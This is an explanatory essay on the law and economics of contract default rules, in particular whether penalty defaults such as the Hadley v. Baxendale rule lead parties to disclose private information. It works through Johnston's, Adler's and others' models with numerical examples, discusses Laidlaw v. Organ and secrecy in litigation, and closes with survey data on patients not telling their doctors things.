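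### Menus of contracts

A carrier with power over price would usually do better with a menu of contracts that differ in price and level of liability. The shipper's choice then reveals something about her. Like the machine seller who withheld the warranty from light users, the carrier has to make the cheap contract unattractive to shippers with a lot at stake.

If only a few shippers have low values, the carrier may choose not to serve them. Suppose eight of ten shippers are high-value, and the carrier can earn $500 from each of them by selling only an expensive contract, or $4,000 in all. If it also sold a cheap contract, it would earn $100 from each of the two low-value shippers. But to keep the high-value shippers from switching to the cheap contract, it would have to offer them a better deal and earn only $420 from each. Its total would fall to $3,560, so it sells only the expensive contract.

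Johnston shows that a legal ceiling on liability could help both kinds of shipper. Suppose a ceiling rules out the $500 contract, and the best remaining way to serve only high-value shippers earns $430 from each, or $3,440. The carrier then prefers to serve everyone for $3,560. Low-value shippers can send their cargo, and high-value shippers keep some rent. The ceiling has to be mandatory because the carrier would lose $440 and never agree to it, and low-value shippers can't pay the carrier to accept it when much of the benefit would go to high-value shippers. In this case neither default leads to bargaining and the limited rule is better, which is awkward for Johnston's general preference.

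Posner thinks menus of contracts prevent any general conclusion about which default is better. To keep high-value shippers from choosing the cheap contract, the carrier sets the damages in that contract below even the low-value shipper's loss, and then takes too little care of the cargo. This happens under both default rules, and the harm depends on how many shippers of each kind there are and how much their values differ.

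Menus of rates also show that shippers will sometimes disclose information to a carrier that has power over price. Johnston notes that Federal Express and household movers charge more for accepting more liability. A customer who asks for extra cover reveals that her parcel is valuable, but if the rates are set in advance, the carrier can't use that to raise the price for her alone. When a buyer asks the hatchback's owner for their lowest price, the owner has no such protection, because the buyer hasn't made a firm offer yet.

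### Insurance from somebody else

A shipper can also buy insurance elsewhere without telling the carrier what she stands to lose. In one case Johnston cites, a customer could accept a limit on a mover's liability for household goods and insure the rest with Lloyd's of London. If competing insurers know how reliable each carrier is, they charge her only for the risk, so she can tell them what she stands to lose without weakening her position.

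With a perfect insurance market, the default would hardly matter. In practice, finding a policy takes some effort, so mostly shippers with a lot at stake will do it, and they are the people the *Hadley* rule was supposed to make speak. The penalty still leads them to disclose the information, but to an insurer, who isn't handling the cargo. The carrier may still feel some pressure to improve, because shippers pay lower premiums if they choose a reliable one, but it doesn't learn which crate needs extra care.

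Outside insurance makes silence much less costly for the shipper. She then has less reason to inform the carrier, which makes matters worse for anyone who wanted the carrier to have the information.

### What turned up in the case reports

Under a strict *Hadley* rule, a shipper who wants damages for an unusual loss has to show that she told the carrier about it. If penalty defaults work, many plaintiffs in reported cases should claim to have given such a warning. Johnston looked through hundreds of cases on consequential damages (losses that follow from a breach, such as lost profits) from a span of about 120 years, including a period when courts read *Hadley* more strictly than they do now. He found almost nobody who claimed to have warned the other side of unusually large losses.

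Johnston calls the survey incomplete, methodologically informal and inconclusive. Disputes that reach a reported judgment aren't typical, since most of the easy ones settle. For much of the period, courts already awarded damages for any foreseeable loss, so people had little reason to ask for more. The record may therefore not be a proper test of the theory.

A more basic problem with searching court reports for disclosure is also that successful disclosure would leave few traces there. A shipper who speaks up and gets a written promise of full cover has no need to argue later about what she said, and if the carrier takes better care because of what she told it, there may be no breach at all. So the survey is a reason to doubt that people often speak up and get nothing in writing, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they speak up.

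If the survey had reached back to 1854, it would have counted the Hadleys, because according to the reported facts their servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped. Johnston describes one later case as very rare, and the shipper in that case did no better than the Hadleys.

In Judge Cerezo's *Affiliated Foods, Inc. v. Puerto Rico Marine Mgmt., Inc.* (1986), a Miami wholesaler booked a shipment of about 33,000 pounds of fruit and vegetables to St. Thomas, in the US Virgin Islands. Its agent told the carrier's booking agent that the food was for a cruise ship and that timely arrival was important. The booking agent suggested the earlier of two sailings but said he couldn't guarantee delivery at a particular time or place. The wholesaler opened the van in St. Thomas and found only cheese. The carrier had mislabeled the produce and left it in San Juan, where it spoiled.

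The cruise ship was due to leave that night, and its operators threatened to sue. The wholesaler flew a replacement order to the next port, Aruba, for $13,600. The carrier refunded the sea freight and paid for the produce but refused to cover the flight. Cerezo found for the carrier. She reasoned that the two sides had not agreed on special terms, because the wholesaler had raised the matter and the carrier had expressly declined to promise anything. She held that if timing mattered that much, the wholesaler should have got a guarantee or found another carrier.

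Johnston writes that the wholesaler said it had told the carrier exactly what would follow from a failed delivery, but the opinion records less. The carrier argued that it never heard about the ship's itinerary or the lack of other suppliers on the island, and the judge didn't decide whether the warning was detailed enough. The case is a poor example of strategic silence because the wholesaler did speak. The carrier wouldn't take on the risk, and the wholesaler shipped anyway.

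### What people write into contracts

Johnston was also answering Richard Epstein, who argued in 1989 that the broad foreseeability rule must be inefficient because so many contracts, including Federal Express's, limit liability to much less. Johnston replied that people write terms only when they want something different from the default, so written terms will always differ from it. He said that finding out what most people want also requires counting the contracts that leave the default in place, and he found many cases in which carriers had not limited their liability.

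He also warns more generally that if strategic worries can keep people from changing a bad default, leaving it alone doesn't show that they like it. Even if they do bargain for a different term, that term may make a poor default, because they might be unable to bargain away from it if it were the default.

Johnston's best evidence that people bargain around the broad rule comes from construction contracts, which routinely set a fixed deduction for each day the builder is late. When New York University complained that $2,000 a day was too little for delay in finishing a law school dormitory, the court held the university to that figure. Johnston reads such clauses as bargaining down, as he predicts, since both sides give up an uncertain award in return for a smaller but certain one. But an owner who names a daily figure also tells the builder something about what delay would cost, so these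 clauses don't quite fit a theory in which owners keep that information to themselves.

### Courts' suspicion of large agreed damages

Johnston argues that if the law is meant to make high-loss shippers reveal themselves and bargain for more cover, courts should readily enforce "liquidated damages" clauses, which fix in advance the sum owed for a breach. But courts are wary of these clauses. Judges ask whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss and whether the actual loss would be hard to measure, and in close cases they strike down as a penalty a figure that looks too high. A shipper who reveals her high losses and bargains for such a clause may therefore find that it is unenforceable.

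The difficulty is probably smaller than it sounds. Under the *Hadley* rule, she can describe her situation, get the carrier to accept liability for the special loss, and collect whatever she actually loses, all without fixing a sum. Courts are suspicious of a clause that would pay her more than she actually loses.

Johnston has his own explanation for the suspicion. Under a generous default, the carrier could pay high-loss shippers to identify themselves, because knowing which cargo is valuable lets it take better care of that cargo and save on damages. But low-loss shippers would then pretend to have high losses in order to collect a large agreed sum. If courts compare that sum with the actual loss and refuse to enforce an inflated one, low-loss shippers no longer profit from lying.

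This would work for a reward that the shipper receives only after a breach. But if the carrier gives her a discount up front, a court will examine her claim only if the delivery fails, so a shipper who lied keeps the discount if her cargo arrives safely.

Johnston thinks his theory explains more of contract law than the information-forcing account does. He makes a related argument from *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 case about a tobacco buyer who kept quiet about the end of a war. But he concedes that existing doctrine may be inefficient, so a theory that fits it isn't necessarily right about which rule is best.

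Johnston's preference for generous defaults also depends on courts enforcing contracts that limit carriers' liability. Without such contracts, a carrier facing an unlimited default charges everyone $800, and only a third of shippers buy. The situation in 1854 may have been similar. According to the legal historian Richard Danzig, on whose account Johnston relies, one aim of the *Hadley* court was to limit carriers' liability when Parliament was about to stop them from limiting it themselves by contract. Johnston accepts that limited liability may be the better default under those conditions, even if nobody bargains around it, because carriers charge less and more people can afford to ship.

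## When does a penalty outweigh the cost of speaking?

The high-loss miller and Johnston's shipper each compare what they would have after speaking with what they can keep by staying silent. The miller speaks because competing carriers charge him only what his shipment costs them, while Johnston's shipper stays silent because her carrier would take everything she gained by speaking.

Call the total gain from the deal without disclosure *T*, and the extra value that disclosure creates *V*. If the informed party speaks, she gets a share *s* of the larger total and pays *c* to negotiate and write the new term. If she stays silent, she keeps *R*. So she speaks if

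*s* × (*T* + *V*) − *c* > *R*

The formula is an illustration and comes from neither article. For the shipper with $1,100 at stake, *T* is $550 and *R* is $250. Suppose telling the carrier about her cargo would add $50 of value through better handling, and writing the term is free. The total rises to $600, and she needs more than $250 of it, or about 42 percent. If negotiating costs her $20, she needs more than 45 percent.

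Under full competition, the customer keeps the whole total, so *s* is 1, as it is for the high-loss miller under the *Hadley* rule. If he keeps quiet, his price covers exactly what it costs to serve him, so he already has all of *T*. The two *T*s cancel, and he speaks whenever *V* is greater than *c*, which is Ayres and Gertner's result, with *V* at $45. Johnston's result follows when a carrier learns the customer's value and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. She keeps nothing, so *s* is 0 and no *V* is large enough to make her speak.

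Most bargains fall in between. In Johnston's example, the carrier could spend $200 on extra care and committed in advance to charging $800 for full cover, which raised the total to $680. The shipper revealed herself because she needed 37 percent of that total to do so and got 44 percent.

### Raising the penalty

If people won't speak, a lawmaker might try to make silence more expensive. Against a carrier with no rivals, this may achieve nothing. Here is the $1,100 shipper again, with lower and lower caps on damages:

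| Cap on damages | Carrier's best price | What she receives on average | Her gain from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $600 | $850 | $250 |
| $300 | $450 | $700 | $250 |
| $0 | $300 | $550 | $250 |

When the damages cap falls, the carrier expects to pay out less, and its customers will pay less for the service. The carrier's best price drops by exactly what the lost cover was worth to the customer, so she keeps $250 even when the law gives her no damages.

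This depends on the carrier resetting its price and on the shipper caring only about its average costs. A business that would fail after one uninsured loss of $1,100 will be hurt by the lower cap even if the price falls to match. Still, a lawmaker who picks a harsher default can't assume that the informed party will bear the extra cost.

The cost of speaking can also outweigh the penalty. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler 1999) describes Bebchuk and Shavell's 1991 model as assuming competing carriers and focusing on this cost. If the cost is so high that nobody speaks, full liability is the better default, because it leads carriers to choose their level of care based on the cargo's full value.

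In the miller example, suppose 800 of 1,000 customers are high-loss millers and speaking costs $50, more than the $45 that extra care would save each of them. Under the *Hadley* rule, they all stay silent and carriers take basic care of every shipment. Under full liability, nobody speaks either, but carriers take extra care of every shipment. This wastes $27 on each of the 200 low-loss shipments and saves $45 on each of the other 800, for a net gain of $30,600 over the *Hadley* rule.

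For freight, the cost of speaking is probably much lower than $50. Adler notes that a carrier can print a schedule of insured amounts and prices on its form and let the customer tick one. If the shipper only has to tick an option, *c* is close to zero, and most of what keeps a shipper quiet must come from *R*.

### Losses that may not happen

Adler mainly argues that a shipper may still benefit from staying silent under the *Hadley* rule even when carriers are perfectly competitive. In the standard model, a failed delivery always costs a high-value shipper more than a low-value one, and the cap on damages means the carrier is not liable for any of the difference. Real losses are less certain. A mechanic might get the mill running again before the new shaft arrives, and then the delay costs the miller nothing.

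In Adler's example, a failed delivery gives a low-value shipper a 60 percent chance of losing $100 in profits, and a high-value shipper a 90 percent chance of losing $200. Suppose the law caps damages at $100. The high-value shipper's penalty is that she can't recover her second $100. But she is more likely than the low-value shipper to claim the first $100, and if the carrier doesn't know she is a high-value shipper, other customers help pay for her claims.

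To see which effect is larger, suppose basic care costs $5 and leaves a 10 percent chance of failure, while extra care costs $12 and cuts that to 5 percent.

| | Low-value shipper | High-value shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost with basic care | $5 + $6 = $11 | $5 + $18 = $23 |
| Full cost with extra care | $12 + $3 = $15 | $12 + $9 = $21 |
| Expected claim under the $100 cap, with basic care | $6 | $9 |

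High-value cargo should get extra care, which would save $2 per shipment. Suppose one shipper in ten is high-value and no shipper discloses the value of their cargo. The average expected claim is $6.30, so carriers charge $11.30. The high-value shipper pays that and expects another $9 of losses that the cap excludes, for a total of $20.30. If she discloses, she pays $21 for full cover with extra care. She is therefore 70 cents better off saying nothing, even if disclosure is free and carriers make no profit from her.

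Her *R* now includes a subsidy of $2.70, the difference between her expected claims of $9 and the $6.30 built into the price. She speaks only if *V* exceeds *c* plus that subsidy. Silence can therefore occur without the market power that Johnston's version of it requires.

The subsidy also shrinks as more high-value shippers share in it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 shippers are high-value. If they all keep quiet, the price is $12.20 and each bears a total cost of $21.20, slightly more than the $21 it would cost to speak. But once 100 of them have spoken, the price for the rest falls to $12 and their total cost to $21, so nobody else gains by speaking. The market can settle with 100 high-value shippers speaking and 300 keeping quiet.

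The model doesn't determine which 100 they are. Adler points out that since they are all indifferent, small differences the model leaves out could send many more or many fewer of them to the other contract. Carriers that guess the number wrong will set the wrong price and take the wrong amount of care.

A harsher cap can help when carriers compete, unlike with Johnston's carriers. If the law limits recovery to $50 and one shipper in ten is high-value, silence costs a high-value shipper $21.65, so she speaks. But carriers then owe only half of an ordinary loss, so they have less reason to look after ordinary cargo, which is most of what they carry.

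Adler considers another remedy, a flat award of $60 for every failed delivery, whatever the customer actually lost. That amount is a low-value shipper's average loss. The high-value shipper would then collect no more often than anyone else and would get no subsidy. Silence would cost her $23, and she would speak if doing so cost less than $2. But a customer who lost nothing would still collect $60. Adler expects some such customers to treat a trivial slip as a breach, and others to demand money for releasing a carrier from a delivery they no longer need.

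### The replies, and some attempts to measure

The same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* carried replies from Ayres and Gertner and from Bebchuk and Shavell. According to Adler's *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted that people may stay silent together under a penalty default even without a powerful carrier. But they insisted that this is not inevitable or necessarily common, and that a penalty default may work well in perhaps a broad range of circumstances.

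Adler agreed "emphatically". He claimed only that penalty defaults are efficient in fewer situations than people had thought. An earlier draft went further, suggesting that doubts about whether people will speak favor the traditional approach of supplying the term most parties want. He cut that suggestion as "glib" because he hadn't said what that approach's advantages were.

That leaves very little disagreement about the logic. The remaining disagreement is about how large the subsidy usually is compared with the value of better care, which algebra can't settle.

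Eric Posner doubted that data could settle the question. He argued that nobody could measure how much buyers value performance, and that even with those figures a lawmaker couldn't add up all the other effects. Geis (2005) tried anyway in *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, using marketing researchers' measurements of what people would pay for pound cake, Coca-Cola and an ergonomic pen to estimate how buyers' valuations are distributed. He then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values at random to compare the *Hadley* rule with full damages.

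The *Hadley* rule did better in all three markets, but Geis notes that it would lose its advantage if high-value buyers were much more likely to suffer consequential losses, which is Adler's case. It would also do worse if contracting cost them much more than it cost other buyers, or if most of the benefit of the disclosed information went to low-value buyers. Geis assumed perfect competition, so his simulation can't settle Johnston's disagreement with Ayres and Gertner.

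The markets Geis studied are also very different from the mill's situation in *Hadley v. Baxendale*. Hardly anyone loses profits when a can of Coke arrives late, and what someone will pay for a pen is at best a rough guide to what they lose without it. Geis showed that real data can supply some of the model's numbers, but he did not observe anyone deciding whether to disclose.

Bar-Gill (2006), in *Quantifying Foreseeability*, calculated the best damages cap for a whole range of buyers instead of just two kinds, again assuming perfect competition. When the cost of speaking is low, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss. It is higher if buyers are more alike and lower if sellers have better technology for performing reliably. A cap at the average loss, which is one natural reading of "ordinary" damages, would therefore be too low.

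A lawmaker would need a lot of information to apply these results. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, argue that the people who draft rules for American business contracts can't get this kind of information. Even a deadline for reporting defects should differ between wheat, which spoils, and machines, which don't, but the drafters write rules for the entire economy. Setting a penalty default well is harder still, because it also depends on who has bargaining power and what each side infers from silence.

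Lawmakers might not need a penalty to draw out information, because parties can sometimes do this themselves. Kostritsky (1998), in *"Why Infer"?*, objects that Ayres and Gertner never compared their legal rule with what parties could do on their own, such as screening customers to find out which kind they are. The carrier's printed schedule of rates, for example, sorts customers without a court's help, and the carrier decides what an unticked box means. This kind of screening works best where someone handles enough similar deals to make a schedule worth printing, so it is less help to two people negotiating a one-off contract.

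### The argument over whether penalty defaults exist

By 2006 the argument had moved to whether contract law has any penalty defaults at all. Posner (2006) argued that it has none in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. In the same symposium, published in the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, the economist Eric Maskin asked whether there is a theoretical rationale for such rules and said he would not address whether the law contains them. Ayres replied to both in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. He read Maskin, somewhat tentatively, as claiming that penalty defaults are not efficient.

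Posner's claim is easier to defend than it sounds, because both famous examples can be described in other ways. The zero-quantity rule looks like a penalty if it is a term the law puts into the contract. It can also be seen as a formality, like a signature, that a contract needs before a court will enforce it, in which case the court has filled no gap. Craswell's observation that refusing to enforce is itself a default counts against this second view, and so does the result in MSSC's case. A buyer who loses its supplier because it wrote "blanket" has been penalized for its silence under either description of the rule.

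In the standard model of *Hadley*, most customers have only ordinary losses and are happy with ordinary damages, so the rule gives the majority what it wants and penalizes only the few with more at stake. Bebchuk and Shavell describe a case in which no high-value customer ever speaks, yet limited liability is still the better default. It saves low-value customers the trouble of contracting out of full liability, which is the traditional majoritarian reason for a default.

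Which rule acts as the penalty can also depend on who knows the law. Limited liability can't prompt shippers to disclose anything if, like Craswell's misinformed buyers, they think they are already fully covered. Adler points out that full liability would instead give the carrier a reason to raise the subject, because the carrier knows the rule and makes the same contract every day. The carrier is then in the same position as the real estate broker in Ayres and Gertner's example.

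Other examples are also scarce. When Adler tried to extend the theory beyond damages, he found no fully described proposal for another default that would sort good contract partners from bad ones. He settled on *Empire Volkswagen*, a 1987 case about a car dealer whose franchise contract did not say whether he could sell other makes. The dealer also sold Fords, and the court held that Volkswagen could insist on exclusivity.

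Adler supposes that financially weak dealers value the freedom to sell other makes more than sound ones do, because it protects them in a downturn. If exclusivity were the default, weak dealers would have to ask for that freedom, which would reveal that they are a credit risk. The manufacturer would then charge them more to borrow, so many would accept exclusivity and say nothing. Adler admits the model is "probably fanciful", and nothing in the opinion suggests the court was thinking about disclosure.

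Posner's claim matters less for the theory than the title of his paper implies. Even if no existing doctrine is a penalty default, such a rule might still be worth adopting. Ayres made much the same point in 2003, when he called it a "straw man" to suppose that leading scholars were trying to predict current law. It is a little odd, then, that three years later he argued that penalty defaults exist, though he had good reason to want real examples. Other fields may be a better place to look for them. Bradley Karkkainen, also writing in the Florida State University Law Review, describes environmental rules that apply only if a company fails to make a satisfactory arrangement of its own.

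### Silence that gives itself away

All of this assumes that people need legal pressure to disclose information. In separate 1981 articles, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions they don't, because others can infer from their silence what they are hiding.

Suppose used cars are graded from 1 to 5, with equal numbers of each grade, and a car is worth $1,000 times its grade. Every seller has a genuine inspection report that states the grade and can choose whether to show it. If nobody does, buyers pay the average, $3,000. Sellers of grade 4 and 5 cars can get more by showing their reports, so they do. Buyers now know that an unreported car is grade 3 or worse and pay $2,000 for it, so the grade 3 sellers show theirs. The price of an unreported car then falls to $1,500, and the grade 2 sellers show theirs too. After this process, which economists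 call unraveling, any car still unreported must be grade 1.

This result depends on four conditions. The report must be verifiable, since otherwise every seller would claim a grade 5. Buyers must know that the seller has a report, or silence might mean that there isn't one. Showing the report must be cheap. If it cost $600, grade 2 sellers would stay quiet, because they gain only $500 by speaking. Buyers must also be suspicious of silence. If they keep paying $2,500 for cars without a disclosed report, sellers of grades 1 and 2 will say nothing, and buyers will overpay them by $1,000 on average.

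A suspicious buyer has the same effect as a penalty default, since both reduce what a party gains by staying silent. But the hatchback's owner can't prove that $7,000 is the least they would take. A buyer who hears "I won't go below $7,500" has no report to check it against, so the unraveling can't start.

Suppose Johnston's shippers can prove what their cargo is worth. Those with less than $600 at stake buy nothing at the usual price, so they lose nothing by proving it, and a carrier might offer them a small discount to win their business. Anyone still silent must have at least $600 at stake, but $600 was already the carrier's best price for that group, so it has no reason to charge them more. A shipper with $650 at stake keeps $25 by staying silent and would keep nothing if she proved her value. The unraveling therefore stops at $600, and the shipper with $1,100 at stake still has her $250.

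Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the basic theory in a laboratory. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or send nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. If unraveling worked perfectly, silence would always mean the number was 1.

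The players with high numbers reported them, but those with low numbers often kept quiet. They gained by this because the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and, on average, guessed too high. The silent players largely expected this. Guessers became more skeptical after repeatedly learning what the hidden numbers had been.

The game had no default terms or bargaining, so it doesn't test penalty defaults, but it suggests that people who rarely face a given kind of silence will infer too little from it. A carrier sees thousands of claims and can learn which customers tend to stay quiet, while someone who buys a used car every eight years gets little practice at interpreting silence.

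## What if disclosure costs the party something outside the deal?

Johnston's shipper keeps quiet because the carrier would raise its price. If carriers compete or have to charge published rates, she no longer has that worry, but she may still fear that the carrier will tell one of her rivals what she said, or that her bank will hear about it. A fair price for the shipment doesn't prevent that kind of harm.

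Call the expected harm outside the deal *x*. The informed party now speaks only if

*s* × (*T* + *V*) − *c* − *x* > *R*

Under full competition this comes down to whether *V*, the value that disclosure adds, is greater than *c* plus *x*.

Suppose a company that makes camping stoves orders valves from a supplier, and the valves have a 10 percent chance of arriving late. Late delivery would cost most customers $10,000, and the law caps damages at that amount. It would cost this company $60,000, because the valves are for a new model that it wants in the shops before summer. If the company explains this, the supplier will spend $1,000 on extra care, which cuts the risk to 4 percent, and will accept liability for the whole loss. Suppliers compete, so the price rises only by what this adds to the supplier's costs. But the supplier also sells valves to a rival stove maker. If the company tells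 the supplier about its launch, there is a 5 percent chance that the rival will find out and release its own model first, which would cost the company $80,000.

| | Says nothing | Discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in price | $0 | $2,400 |
| Expected loss that damages don't cover | $5,000 | $0 |
| Expected harm from a leak | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $5,000 | $6,400 |

Disclosure would save the company $2,600 if there were no risk of a leak. Because there is a risk, the company does better to say nothing and accept the penalty, even though the supplier would have treated it fairly.

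As with Johnston's shipper, a lower cap wouldn't persuade the company to disclose, because the price would fall by as much as the lost cover was worth. A large enough fine for silence would, but disclosure would cost the company an expected $4,000 to save $2,600 through better care. Part of that $4,000 isn't lost to society, because the rival gains some of the sales. But a company that expects to lose its head start has less reason to design a new stove.

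### Proving the loss

Suppose the company discloses anyway and gets full cover, and then the valves arrive late. The company is entitled to $60,000, but it has to prove the loss by showing how many stoves it would have sold, at what price, and what each one costs to make. American courts allow broad discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, so the supplier's lawyers can ask for the company's sales forecasts and its contracts with retailers. If the retailers then learned how much the company makes on each stove, they would push for lower prices. If that cost the company $70,000 over the next few years, it would do better to drop the claim.

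*The Secrecy Interest in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Bernstein 2000) raises this problem about expectation damages, the usual remedy for breach. Expectation damages are meant to leave the wronged party as well off as if the other side had kept its promise. Economists of law generally favor them, partly because they make a party considering breach take the other side's loss into account. Ben-Shahar and Bernstein don't directly dispute that work, but they point out that it assumes the wronged party can reveal, at no cost, the information needed to prove its loss. They argue that expectation damages may be less desirable than the literature suggests if one side has private information and discovery is broad.

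If the supplier can make the same calculation as the company and guess that it won't sue, a nominal liability of $60,000 gives the supplier little reason to spend $1,000 on care. The company's unwillingness to sue also weakens the *Hadley* rule, which rewards disclosure with full damages. A company that would never show its financial records in court has little use for that reward, so it has less reason to tell the supplier about its potential losses.

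Some remedies don't require the company to disclose its books. When a seller fails to deliver standard goods, the buyer can usually claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, and both figures are easy to find without asking about the buyer's plans. But that measure leaves out the lost summer sales, which are most of the loss here. The two sides could instead agree in advance on daily damages, as construction contracts do, which would leave the company with much less to prove. But if the supplier challenged the figure as a penalty, the court might still want to see the forecasts behind it.

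A judge can also limit who sees sensitive documents, and the parties can agree to settle disputes in private arbitration. Either would help keep the retailers from learning the company's margins, but the supplier's lawyers would still see them.

### The tobacco buyer

The law sometimes lets people stay silent and profit from it. The best-known American example involves tobacco.

On the evening of February 18, 1815, Hector Organ was in New Orleans bargaining over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco with Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co. According to the record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), three men came back from the British fleet that night with news that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. One man's brother, who had a one-third interest in the profits of Organ's purchase, told Organ the next morning. Organ called on Girault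 soon after sunrise. Girault hadn't heard about the treaty and asked whether there was any news that might raise the value of the tobacco. Organ apparently said nothing, and they closed the deal at $7,544.69.

A handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock. The tobacco's value rose by 30 to 50 percent, giving Organ a gain of between $2,300 and $3,800. Laidlaw handed the tobacco over, then took it back by force, and Organ sued.

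The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ. Chief Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that Organ had no duty to pass on the news. He thought the opposite rule would be difficult to keep within proper limits when both sides have equal access to information. But neither side could say anything "tending to impose upon the other", and the Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so. Laidlaw's lawyer had argued that silence in reply to a direct question was as deceptive as a false answer. The case is therefore good authority for not volunteering information, but weaker authority for staying silent when asked.

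A long note in the report of the case retells an ancient version of the argument, Cicero's story of a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a shortage, knowing that many more ships are close behind. The philosopher Diogenes thought the merchant could keep quiet and sell at the going price, but his pupil Antipater thought this was bad faith.

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, asked instead how the silent party came to know. Some people acquire information by deliberate effort, like the mining company with its surveys, and others by chance. A duty to disclose mainly discourages those who search for information.

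It isn't obvious which side of this line Organ falls on, because he may have just been lucky in his friends or may have made an effort to have friends who heard things early. *Mistake in Contract* sets out a later refinement, under which it also matters what the information is good for. Productive information helps people make more or use things better, while redistributive information only changes who gets the money. On this view, when somebody has worked to get information, the law should protect it if it is productive and require disclosure if it is merely redistributive. Organ's news looks almost entirely redistributive, since the whole city could read it within a few hours of sunrise and nobody grew any more tobacco because he heard it first. The stove company's launch plan has a much better claim to protection, since the company put work into it and customers get a new stove.

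### Do *Laidlaw* and *Hadley* conflict?

Johnston argues that a broad reading of *Laidlaw* conflicts with the information-forcing account of *Hadley*. In *Laidlaw*, Organ could keep quiet about what the tobacco was worth and still demand every barrel. The miller in *Hadley* also has private information about what the deal is worth to him, but he loses most of his compensation if he keeps quiet.

Judge Richard Posner (the father of Eric Posner) had tried to reconcile the cases in his treatise on the economics of law. In his account, the *Hadley* limit doesn't apply to the profit a party loses on the deal itself. Organ could have claimed the rise in the tobacco's value if Laidlaw had refused to deliver, even without having mentioned the treaty. If the limit applied there too, a good bargainer would have to explain before signing why the goods were underpriced, and would lose the reward for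 noticing. The limit applies to the miller because he claimed profits his mill would have made afterwards.

Johnston calls this "ingenious, but unpersuasive". He accepts that the law distinguishes between the two losses, but he thinks the reason for protecting Organ applies equally to many people in the miller's position. His example is an 1868 case about a shipment for a new sawmill in the Pacific Northwest. The mill would have been the first in the area and could have made very high profits. A strict *Hadley* rule would force the shipper either to tell the carrier about this opportunity or to bear the risk of losing it. Yet Organ was allowed to say nothing, although the shipper had invested far more than he had, and more usefully.

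The two cases are legally consistent enough. Neither makes silence unlawful, and a miller who says nothing still has a valid contract with less cover. Johnston's complaint is about policy, and as a policy complaint it seems fair. If the sawmill's owner has to describe her plans to a carrier that also works for other timber companies, she faces the same problem as the stove company and may well choose to go without the cover.

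Kronman's distinction would resolve part of the conflict. The Hadleys learned about their broken shaft through bad luck, while the sawmill's owner presumably went looking for her opportunity. But the *Hadley* rule doesn't depend on how a customer learned what was at stake. Marshall's remark about equal access doesn't help much either. Johnston points out that nothing in the record suggests Laidlaw could have heard the news as quickly as Organ did. Two sides almost never have equal access if that means facing the same cost and the same reward for finding something out.

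Kim Lane Scheppele's book *Legal Secrets* sorts the cases by what the other side suspects. According to the review *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, she expects courts to tolerate "shallow" secrets but not "deep" ones, which the other side doesn't know exist. Even a shallow secret must be disclosed if the other side had almost no chance of discovering it. Girault's question suggests he knew there might be something to learn. A carrier likewise knows that some customers have a lot at stake, and it can ask them. Under this test, the miller could probably keep his secret, and perhaps Organ could too, though Girault had very little time to find out.

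Johnston's solution is to drop the information-forcing reading. Under the broad foreseeability rule courts now apply, high-value shippers can often stay silent and still collect damages, which is roughly the freedom Organ had.

### What patients don't tell their doctors

In all of these cases the listener is on the other side of a bargain, so it's hard to rule out that a silent party is simply protecting its price. Medicine is a cleaner test, because a doctor who hears that a patient never exercises doesn't charge more for the visit and is supposed to use the answer for the patient's benefit. Silence can also harm the patient, since a doctor who doesn't know about one drug may prescribe another that reacts badly with it.

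Patients still withhold information from health care providers. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys from 2015 that asked American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a provider any of seven things. In the first survey, of 2,011 people with an average age of 36, 81.1 percent said they had. In the second, of 2,499 people aged 50 or over, 61.4 percent said so.

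The most common secret was disagreement with the provider's advice, which 45.7 percent of the younger group and 31.4 percent of the older group had withheld. The second most common was not understanding the instructions, at 31.8 and 24.3 percent. About a fifth of each group had not mentioned that they didn't exercise, and 13.9 percent of the younger group and 8.8 percent of the older group had hidden taking somebody else's prescription medicine.

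The same surveys asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among respondents who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5 percent in the first survey and 40.0 percent in the older group had kept at least one from a provider.

People could give several reasons each time. The table shows how often they chose each of four reasons, with the first survey's figure before the older group's.

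| Reason for not telling | Everyday matters | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want to be judged or lectured | 82% / 64% | 66% / 53% |
| Embarrassed | 61% / 50% | 73% / 71% |
| Didn't want a difficult change or treatment to follow | 33% / 35% | 62% / 51% |
| Didn't want it in the medical record | 35% / 31% | 57% / 53% |

Worry about the medical record is the reason closest to the stove company's, because people other than the doctor may see the record. It came up in about a third of the everyday cases and more than half of the serious ones. For everyday matters, about 13 percent of the answers in each survey mentioned fear that the provider would tell the patient's family. Embarrassment and fear of a lecture were more common than either of these worries, but those harms come from the doctor hearing the answer.

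Some people stay silent for reasons unrelated to harm. In roughly a third of the everyday cases, people said they hadn't thought the information mattered, and many hadn't wanted to take up more of the provider's time. A patient who sees no point in mentioning a herbal pill isn't hiding it to avoid a penalty, and might tell a doctor straight away if the doctor explained why it mattered.

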